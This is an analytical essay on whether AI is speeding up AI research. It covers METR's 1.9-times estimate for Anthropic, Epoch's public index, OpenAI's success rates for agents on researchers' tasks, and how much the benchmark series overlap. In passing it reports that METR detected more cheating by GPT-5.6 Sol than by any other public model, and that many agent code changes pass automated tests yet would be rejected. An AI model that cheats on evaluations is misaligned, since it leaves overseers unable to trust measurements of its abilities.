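METR's interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about how to analyse the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Including models from other developers gave 1.4 times.

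According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. For this to explain the whole gap, Anthropic's true earlier pace would have to be 36% higher than measured (1.9 / 1.4 = 1.36). The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case other developers' scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models were improving. An outside group could help decide between the two by running old models from several developers on private tasks that none of them had seen.

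*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports some disagreement and uncertainty within the team, although most members came to think that the pace had roughly doubled. METR's overall judgement of 1.3 to 3 times is wider than the statistical interval, which is sensible given how much the result depends on the choice of analysis.

METR lists reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives them in German translation. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, or because the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world impact.

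The claim about AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the claim about pace. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing training compute faster than before, but this does not prove that AI caused the speedup. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% share would not apply to the whole year.

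METR had good reason to give the staff polls little weight. Staff put little effort into their answers, and making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

### Whether METR's own results feed into the estimate

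METR's time horizons are one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, the ECI. Anthropic combines Epoch's public data with its own to build its version of the index, which METR uses to estimate how fast Anthropic is progressing. If the data Anthropic uses includes the time horizons, METR's estimate is based partly on its own earlier work.

METR's assessment builds on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, but it is unclear whether that version includes METR's own time horizons. Anthropic could have used a copy of Epoch's data from before Epoch added the horizons, or it could have left them out. If it did include them, METR's assessment rests partly on METR's own data.

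Even if there is a loop, it probably has little effect. METR's horizons would be one benchmark among hundreds and, as with the ECI, would hardly affect models that METR has not measured. METR may well not have measured the unreleased models, which matter most for the new trend. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the slope ratio from a refit without METR's horizons.

Shared subject matter is a more likely source of agreement between METR's results and the AECI. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the two correlate fairly well, as one would expect if the AECI also relied heavily on agentic coding tasks.

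The whole estimate depends much more on Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic improved its scaffold in 2026 without retesting older models, the newer models would get too much credit, and METR's calculation would include the error. METR had better access than any outside reader to look for such problems, but checking supplied data is still weaker than running separate tests.

### Why Epoch's public index shows no similar change

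Epoch's public trend, by contrast, has risen at a nearly steady 14 points a year since it sped up in 2024. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the best public score would have been about 13 points above that trend line by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score was less than one point above it.

Epoch AI's and METR's results describe different changes, so neither confirms the other. They are easy to confuse because both amount to a 90% acceleration, which METR gives as a ratio of 1.9. Epoch AI's result refers to April 2024 and METR's to October 2025.

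| | Epoch's public index | AECI in METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 59, from Epoch, leaderboards and developers | Hundreds, mostly internal, joined to Epoch's data |
| Models in the trend | Leading public models from all developers | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | October 2025 |
| Ratio of later pace to earlier pace | 1.85 | 1.9 |

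The choice of developers explains part of the contrast. Epoch's best score can come from any company, so if Anthropic starts behind, it can speed up without raising that score. METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers included suggests how large this effect is. If the public ratio since October 2025 is about 1, going from 1.9 to 1.4 closes almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from the other differences or from error.

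The mix of benchmarks can have a similar effect, even when each index correctly averages the same progress. Suppose growth in coding ability speeds up from 12 points a year to 24, while mathematical ability keeps rising by 12. An index that gives coding 80% of the weight would then rise by 21.6 points a year, 1.8 times the earlier rate. An index that gives coding 25% would rise by 15 points a year, 1.25 times the earlier rate.

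A public index cannot include a model before its release, so a longer wait between training and release would slow the public trend even if internal progress continued at the same pace. If an analyst dated older models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points would appear too early and the recent slope would be too steep. For example, a gain of 20 points over 15 months is 16 points a year, but dating the last model three months earlier would raise the rate to 20 points a year.

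The steady public trend is therefore not strong evidence against METR's finding, but it limits how far readers should generalise from it. METR found that Anthropic's internal models were improving faster on Anthropic's set of tests, not that the industry's best public models were improving twice as fast. If the internal acceleration is real and reaches public products, future Anthropic models should score well above Epoch's trend line when Epoch tests them. If they stay on the line, it becomes more likely that the internal benchmarks or the links between the two data sets explain the apparent acceleration.

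### Anthropic's response and the dispute over a factor of two

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

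That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding simple checks, such as how much the slope ratio changes without one benchmark family or one model. Anthropic could perhaps publish those without revealing how it trains its models. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full text. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how fast its progress appeared. The direction of any bias is not obvious, because fast progress might please investors but worry regulators.

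The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a safety threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

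METR's estimate is compatible with her view but does not prove it. The central figure of 1.9 is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side. The baselines also differ slightly. The policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR uses its average pace before October 2025. If the first pace was faster, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

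Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also called it plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR's figure of 1.97 comes from one indicator in that private version, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

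In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator can check a company's wording against private figures in this way without running new tests, and METR's access was probably most useful for this check.

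Cotra also compares the doubling with the staff polls. If training compute and better algorithms contributed equally to earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at about ten times, close to the 12 times that staff report.

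Cotra calls this calculation very uncertain, and the match only weakly supports either number. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same increase in algorithmic progress would require only about three to five times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Her calculation also starts from METR's estimate of a doubling, so it is not a separate measurement of pace.

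McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. If that analysis uses the same AECI scores, it could explain METR's estimate but not independently confirm it. An independent test would require another organisation to run the unreleased models, and older Anthropic models, on its own tasks. METR's update two weeks later does not provide this test, because Kinniment and colleagues evaluate public models.

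## Measurements from real work inside AI companies

Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. This work includes neither METR's tasks nor Epoch's benchmarks, so the figures could be used to check both. The writer Ramez Naam uses them in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the longest tasks agents can handle are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that agents are improving more slowly. The data support the first claim well, but the second depends on small changes in success rates, which could be caused by changes in the work agents are given.

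### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers January to July. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, this method would report a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

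An update in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful longer tasks. OpenAI changed its methodology between the two reports, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

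Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

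In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the lower success rates, because an agent can finish some multi-day tasks with guidance and still fail most four-hour tasks when it works alone.

### Naam's comparison

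Naam converts the companies' success rates into time horizons. At 80% success, he gets about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind's chart, published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period, so it cannot show a rate of improvement.

He says the horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That puts the inferred horizons at about six and nine hours, respectively. He says the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

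His argument about pace is based only on OpenAI. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If this continues, the gap between benchmarks and real work will keep growing.

### Why the horizons are so much shorter

If the gap stayed constant, a given ability would arrive later in real work, but the pace of progress would be the same. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, real work would trail the inferred horizons by about 22 months.

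Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI assume workers with different expertise. METR's task lengths reflect the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI assumes such an expert, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about 3.3-fold, or a little over seven months of progress, but the whole gap remains if OpenAI assumes an ordinary engineer.

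Real work may also have a stricter standard of success. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. An OpenAI researcher who needs usable code would presumably reject some of these changes too.

Even a small share of impossible tasks reduces an 80% horizon considerably. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If success falls with task length as gradually as in OpenAI's October figures, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 and the 50% horizon by only 1.4. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, and its size strongly affects the result. He does not describe a similar adjustment for Google, and its absence could account for some of the difference between nine minutes and 16.

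The gap still matters, because OpenAI's figures are a better guide than a week-long benchmark horizon to whether an agent can do an hour of a researcher's work. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using METR's chart to judge this.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check if we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through each month's two rates.

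| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 50% level, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023. At the 80% level they improved much more slowly, as Naam says. The two levels differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's, but the match is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and the one here is extrapolated from much longer tasks.

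The estimate of slow growth at 80% is very sensitive to the data. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling time at the 80% level would be 4.5 months instead of 19. The 50% doubling time would change less, from 5.0 months to 3.6. Success rates for tasks of 10 or 20 minutes would give a much firmer estimate of the 80% horizon.

Naam's period is also short. At METR's pace, a horizon should grow by slightly less than one doubling in the four months from June to October. With a curve as flat as October's, a full doubling would raise success on 16-minute tasks only from 72% to 80%, so an error of eight percentage points in either month could hide it.

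OpenAI's other results show no general slowdown. On its internal version of Epoch's index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. The faster rise makes it unlikely that stagnating models explain a slow 80% trend, though it does not show that agents became better at real research.

### Changes in the work given to agents

METR gives every model in a comparison the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose new ones every day. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same estimated length.

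The effect could easily be large enough to matter. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks for the serving systems, and researchers replaced 15 of every 100 monitoring tasks with these coding tasks, overall success would fall by about eight points even though the agents had become no worse at either task. That fall would be enough to hide the doubling in the previous example.

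There are reasons to expect some movement in this direction. OpenAI's September report says researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, which makes it easier to try a task that will probably fail. Agent running time per researcher also grew 11-fold from May to October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

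But the mix of tasks can also shift toward work that agents do well. Between January and August, researchers made much more use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. According to Infobae, OpenAI itself warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. These changes are unlikely to explain all of it, because raising success from 23% to 46% through the mix alone would require about 43 of every 100 tasks to move from a kind with 25% success to one with 79%.

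A changing workload could therefore make progress look slower or faster than it was. This equally weakens Naam's evidence for slow growth and the support for METR from the five-month doubling time at the 50% level.

### What the company figures share with the other series

The tasks are new, but several other parts of the measurement are familiar.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's research tasks |
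|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A suite that METR assembles | Work that researchers delegate |
| Human times | Recorded for most tasks, estimated for the rest | Estimated |
| Judging success | Mainly programs, with reviewers checking for cheating | An AI classifier |
| Models | Mostly public, tested one at a time | Whatever researchers use, including internal models |
| Who measures | An outside organisation | The developer |

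Both series follow models from the same few developers. Naam also uses METR's idea of a horizon, so if errors in estimated human times grow with task length, they would distort both his doubling times and METR's. OpenAI sorts research work with a classification that Epoch AI developed, which affects the labels but not the success rates.

The greatest weakness is that each company measures itself. OpenAI chooses the sessions, the classifier and the rules for excluding tasks, and outsiders cannot read the sessions. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that people must correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, the success rates are too high. OpenAI has an interest in showing progress, but it also published unflattering figures for some kinds of work, which makes it less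 likely that it chose only the best results.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still ran the tests itself and reported detecting more cheating than with any other public model in the same scaffold. OpenAI's real-work figures have had no comparable outside test.

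OpenAI's figures are still more separate from METR's results than some measures that people cite alongside METR's. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists METR, the ECI and RE-Bench as "various metrics" that all show exponential growth. RE-Bench is part of METR's suite, so that list counts some of METR's tasks twice. OpenAI's figures include none of those tasks, so Naam's challenge deserves an answer even if his evidence on pace is thin.

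### Replies and more realistic tests

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have replied to Naam directly. The closest thing to a reply is Todd's observation, made before Naam's article, that models had improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on the rest. This suggests that models reach a given level later on messy work but improve at about the same rate. OpenAI's 50% horizons fit that view, but its 80% horizons do not. Even METR's messiest tasks, however, were tidier than original research.

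The AI Futures Project and other forecasters have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction from Naam, shortening their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Their shorter forecasts do not answer Naam, because METR based that assessment largely on benchmark scores. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. Cotra, who is among those alarmed by recent progress, told readers that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

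METR has studied the difference between benchmarks and real work for some time, and Naam credits it for this. In February 2026, Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on how much time the agent saved them. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster progress in public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms. These records don't rely on artificial tasks, but more people or computing power can also speed up discoveries.

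Studies of people at work have trouble measuring how long each task takes because, as METR found, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, instead tests judgement directly. The models failed to design a useful evaluation, which supports Naam's view that success on checkable tasks does not carry over fully to research. But this result covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

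OpenAI could test Naam's claim about pace by saving a random sample of tasks from March, with the files as they stood then, and running each later model on them. People outside the company could judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This would keep the tasks and the standard of success the same. If the 80% horizon on the saved tasks doubled every four or five months while the everyday figure barely rose, harder assignments would explain the slow trend. If both barely rose, Naam would be right that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. METR's staff could run the same test at Anthropic, where Mother Jones reports that six of them will have "employee-like" access.

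## How much the series overlap, counted

A simple count of shared inputs can be misleading. Six of the seven inputs to the three smaller series in Epoch's April 2026 comparison are also inputs to the ECI, the largest series. Yet the four series overlap by only 3.3% on the standard measure medical researchers use for how far reviews draw on the same studies. Such a count also leaves out shared methods and shared ways of estimating human times, which for some pairs matter more than shared tasks.

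### Each pair, layer by layer

The table compares METR's time horizons, the ECI, UK AISI's cyber series, Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI), and OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' tasks. "Partly" means partly shared.

| Pair | Tasks | Human timings | Software | Models | Method | Dates | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and ECI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
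| METR and UK AISI | Separate | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| METR and AECI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Separate | Unknown |
| METR and OpenAI | Separate | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| ECI and UK AISI | Separate | Separate | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shared | Separate |
| ECI and AECI | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Shared | Separate | Partly |
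| ECI and OpenAI | Separate | Separate | Unknown | Partly | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| UK AISI and AECI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Separate | Separate |
| UK AISI and OpenAI | Separate | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| AECI and OpenAI | Separate | Unknown | Unknown | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

*Tasks are the test items themselves, not the skills they require. Human timings count as partly shared if two bodies estimate them in similar ways. Dates are those of each body's main recent trend or, for METR and UK AISI, of UK AISI's comparison.*

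Nearly every pair of series has some models in common, so the models column hardly distinguishes them. The pairs differ most in whether they share tasks, a method or published results. METR and UK AISI use the same method but have separate tasks and results, so their agreement is a good check on METR's tasks but a poor check on its curve. The ECI and the AECI share a method and some data, so a flaw in Epoch's equation would affect both.

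The overlap between METR and the ECI is less serious than the marks in every column suggest, because the marks for tasks, human timings and published results come mostly from one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, METR's time horizons. But the single "partly" under human timings for METR and UK AISI could matter a great deal, because a shared error in those estimates could distort both doubling times.

Few people compare the ECI with UK AISI's cyber series, but the comparison is promising because the two share no tasks, human times or results, and both come from outside the AI companies. However, the ECI is measured in points and UK AISI's horizons in minutes, so an analyst can compare only the dates when each series changed pace. Converting ECI points into horizons would reintroduce METR's data.

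Ten of the 13 unknown marks involve the AECI, because most of its tests are internal to Anthropic. The International AI Safety Report has no row because it ran no models. If it had one, its charts of METR's and Epoch's results would be marked "shared" with the originals in every column.

### The corrected covered area

Medical researchers often write overviews, which combine the findings of earlier reviews. If five reviews all find that a treatment works, they may simply have included the same trials. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced the corrected covered area (CCA) to measure this overlap:

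CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

The CCA is calculated from a table with a row for each of r distinct studies, a column for each of c reviews, and a tick wherever a review includes a study. N is the number of ticks. Every study has at least one tick, which is not evidence of overlap, so the formula, (N − r) / (rc − r), subtracts r from both the number of ticks and the number of cells. The result is 0% if no study appears in more than one review and 100% if every review includes every study. In one of Pieper and colleagues' examples, four reviews cover 12 distinct studies and the table has 22 ticks, so the CCA is (22 − 12) / (48 − 12), or 28%. They call overlap slight up to 5%, moderate from 6% to 10%, high from 11% to 15% and very high above that.

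Epoch's four measures fit the same scheme, with benchmarks in place of studies. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI. The other inputs come from Epoch AI's description of the April study:

| Measure | Inputs | Also in the ECI | Containment in the ECI | CCA of this measure and the ECI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Mathematics index | 5 | 4 | 80% | 6.7% |
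| WeirdML V2 index | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.7% |

The ECI includes all of the mathematics index's five inputs except MathArena. The four series (c = 4) have 59 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 66 inputs counting repeats (N), and 59 + 1 = 60 distinct inputs (r). The corrected covered area (CCA) is therefore 6 / 180, or 3.3%, which counts as slight overlap.

### Why a low figure can hide almost complete overlap

The CCA is low here because one series is far larger than the rest. If the ECI also included MathArena, it would contain every input of the other three series, but the CCA would still be only about 4%. The actual 3.3% is therefore close to the maximum for series of these sizes.

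Pieper and colleagues describe a similar case, in which three reviews include the same five studies and a fourth includes 50 others. The CCA is 6.1%, but it would fall to 0.3% if the fourth review included 1,000 studies, even though the first three would still be identical. The CCA is a reasonable measure of how much of the whole body of evidence is duplicated, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the three small reviews confirm one another.

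Containment, the share of one series' inputs that another also uses, is a better measure of overlap here. It depends on direction. All of METR's series is in the ECI, but METR's horizons are only one of the ECI's 59 inputs. Adding METR's chart to the ECI gives a reader no new data, though it does show METR's results separately. METR's small weight also limits how far an error in its results can move the ECI, so 100% containment does not mean that the two have the same errors.

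Measuring overlap separately for each group of reviews can reveal large differences. In the medical overview *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a CCA of 38.3% among reviews of injured children but no shared studies among reviews of adults. For each outcome in children, they took the result from one review and used the others only to check it. A reader of AI charts could do the same by choosing one series for each kind of task.

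The CCA also depends on how one sets up the table. Epoch's measures allow several reasonable counts:

| Counting rule | N | r | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECI's September 2026 list | 66 | 60 | 3.3% |
| Old and new versions of FrontierMath merged | 64 | 58 | 3.4% |
| HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA listed separately | 70 | 62 | 4.3% |
| An ECI with 41 benchmarks, including all six shared ones | 48 | 42 | 4.8% |
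| An ECI with 41 benchmarks, without METR's horizons | 48 | 43 | 3.9% |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's count from June 2026, which may not have included METR's horizons. If it didn't, METR's containment in the ECI would be 0% rather than 100%, but the CCA would change by less than one percentage point.

Removing cells that could never contain a tick changes the CCA more. METR's series and WeirdML V2 are each a single benchmark by definition, so 59 of the 60 cells in each column must be blank. Without those 118 cells, the same six repeats give a CCA of 6 / 62, or 9.7%. The mathematics index could only include mathematics benchmarks, and about nine of the 60 clearly qualify. Also removing the other 51 cells in its column raises the CCA to 6 / 11, or 55%.

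Medical researchers have had the same difficulty. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, set up the table in 16 ways for each of seven overviews. Within a single overview, the highest and lowest CCA differed by 1.2 to 13.5 percentage points. They also call the usual thresholds arbitrary, so the label "slight" adds little to a figure of 3.3%.

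Some inputs also carry more information than others. *Weighted corrected covered area (wCCA)* (Ying, Bougioukas and colleagues, 2025) weights each study by the square root of its number of participants. In its example, two reviews of mineral supplements and malaria share one trial, and the CCA is 5.3%. The weighted figure is 6.6%, but it would be 11.5% if the shared trial had 2,836 participants instead of 836. Benchmarks have no participants, but an analyst could weight them by their influence on the fit. If each of the six shared benchmarks had three times the weight of each of the others, the figure for Epoch's measures would rise from 3.3% to 8.3%.

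No version of the CCA covers the other layers of sharing, such as a borrowed method. It would be zero for METR and UK AISI's cyber series because they share no tasks, even though UK AISI took its method from METR.

### Why correlated benchmarks do not settle the matter

One might instead measure overlap by how closely benchmarks agree on how to rank models. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

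These figures fit Epoch's view that performance on most benchmarks depends on one general ability, but they cannot show how much of the agreement comes from shared errors. They are also imprecise for some pairs, because Epoch required only five models in common per pair. With five models, two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was higher, at 0.90, but each of those benchmarks is an input to the ECI.

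The spread of models' release dates makes correlations between benchmarks harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data over long periods tend to have higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's horizons in this analysis run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

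An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Three series score the same five models, released at equal intervals. Series A rises by an average of 10 points per model, and series B and C each rise by an average of five.

| Model | A | B | C | A's deviation from trend | B's deviation | C's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19 | 22 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | 19 | 27 | 24 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
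| 3 | 28 | 30 | 28 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 39 | 33 | 34 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 52 | 41 | 42 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Correlation with A | | 0.97 | 0.99 | | 0 | 1 |

If the deviations from trend are all measurement error, B's errors are unrelated to A's, while C's are identical to A's. The ordinary correlations with A barely differ (0.97 for B and 0.99 for C), and both rank correlations are 1. Only the deviations show that B, unlike C, is a separate check on A's individual scores.

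Real deviations are harder to interpret because they include true differences between models. A model that is unusually good for its release date should be above the trend in every accurate series, so correlated deviations do not prove that two series share errors. If the pace of progress changes, deviations from a straight line will also follow a similar curve in both series. The analyst should then fit a curve, or compare only models released within a few months of one another.

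Deviations from the trend also don't show errors in the trend itself, such as the timing errors that METR and UK AISI may share. Comparing deviations can show whether two series contain errors for the same models, but finding a shared error in the doubling time requires a different check.

### Temperature records and climate models

Climate researchers have shown that a shared input can narrow the range of published results so much that they look like strong confirmation from separate groups. *Consequential differences in satellite-era sea surface temperature trends across datasets*, by Menemenlis, Vecchi and colleagues, compared five records of global temperature from 1982 to 2024, excluding the polar regions. Warming in the five records ranged from 0.185 to 0.192 °C per decade, a difference of only 0.007 °C.

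The five records use only two sets of sea surface temperatures, and sea covers 74% of the area in question. Two of the records, GISTEMP and NOAAGlobalTemp, also take land temperatures from the same version of GHCN, a large collection of weather-station records. According to the Climate Data Guide's *Summary of global surface temperature datasets*, an older version of a third record, HadCRUT, drew on GHCN stations along with other sources. Counting each record's sea and land source gives ten inclusions of six distinct sources, and a CCA of 4 / 24, or 17%. That is very high on the usual scale, even though it doesn't count weather stations that appear in more than one land source.

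Menemenlis and colleagues then replaced the shared sea data, combining the land data from each of the five records with each of four widely used sets of sea temperatures. The 20 combinations showed warming of 0.159 to 0.222 °C per decade, a range nine times as wide as that of the published records, so the shared sea data had made the rate look more certain than it was. The shared data had not created the trend, because every combination still showed clear warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already warned that the records have "far fewer methodological degrees of freedom" than their number suggests.

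The four sets of sea temperatures use much of the same raw data from ships, buoys and satellites, yet their trends differ by up to about 70%, largely because each group corrects the measurements and fills gaps differently. Results from AI tests may likewise differ even when the tasks are shared. Two bodies that ran the same tasks with different scaffolds and scoring rules might disagree more than two that reused the same finished scores.

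Climate models raise a further problem because modelling centres borrow code from one another. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell warn that duplicated code and shared data can bias averages, overstate the number of separate models and create spurious correlations. *On the effective number of climate models* (Pennell, 2009) starts from the usual practice of averaging many models as if each gave independent information. A later study by Pennell and a colleague tested how well 24 models simulated the twentieth-century climate. Using two methods, it estimated that the effective number of models was much less than 24, and found that each added model brought less new information.

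Even weak correlations between errors can greatly reduce the effective number of series. By the formula for that number, 24 models count as only about seven independent ones if the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1.

Pennell's study also found similarities between models from different centres. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) describe a common shortcut, which is to take one simulation from each centre, but say it is unclear where to draw the line when centres share a core or components. The equivalent for AI, taking one series per organisation, would count METR, Epoch and UK AISI as three despite the shared inputs and methods in the table.

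### Checks that publishers could run

In medicine, Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021) suggest comparing an analysis of all reviews with one limited to reviews that have no studies in common (*Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*). Epoch could likewise fit the ECI without the six benchmarks that the other three measures use. If the trend changed, the cause could be the overlap or the loss of much of the index's mathematics content. To tell which, Epoch could run another fit that instead removes six other benchmarks of similar age and subject, where enough exist, and see whether the trend changes as much.

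Replacing an input avoids some of this difficulty, as the temperature study shows. Epoch could replace METR's horizons with UK AISI's if UK AISI supplied the scores for each model. The index would keep a measure of long tasks without relying on METR's tasks and timings, though it would still depend on METR's method.

METR could divide its task families into two random halves and fit a trend to each. If task errors are independent, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the full suite's, and the difference between the two halves has four times the full suite's variance. The typical gap is therefore twice the full suite's standard error. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161). If all of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, results of 118 days for one half and 145 for the other would be typical.

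That 23% gap is larger than the 12% gap between UK AISI's figures for software and cyber tasks, though UK AISI's figures are for a different success level and a shorter period. Random halves still share a scaffold, contractors and method, so a match between them would not rule out errors from those sources.

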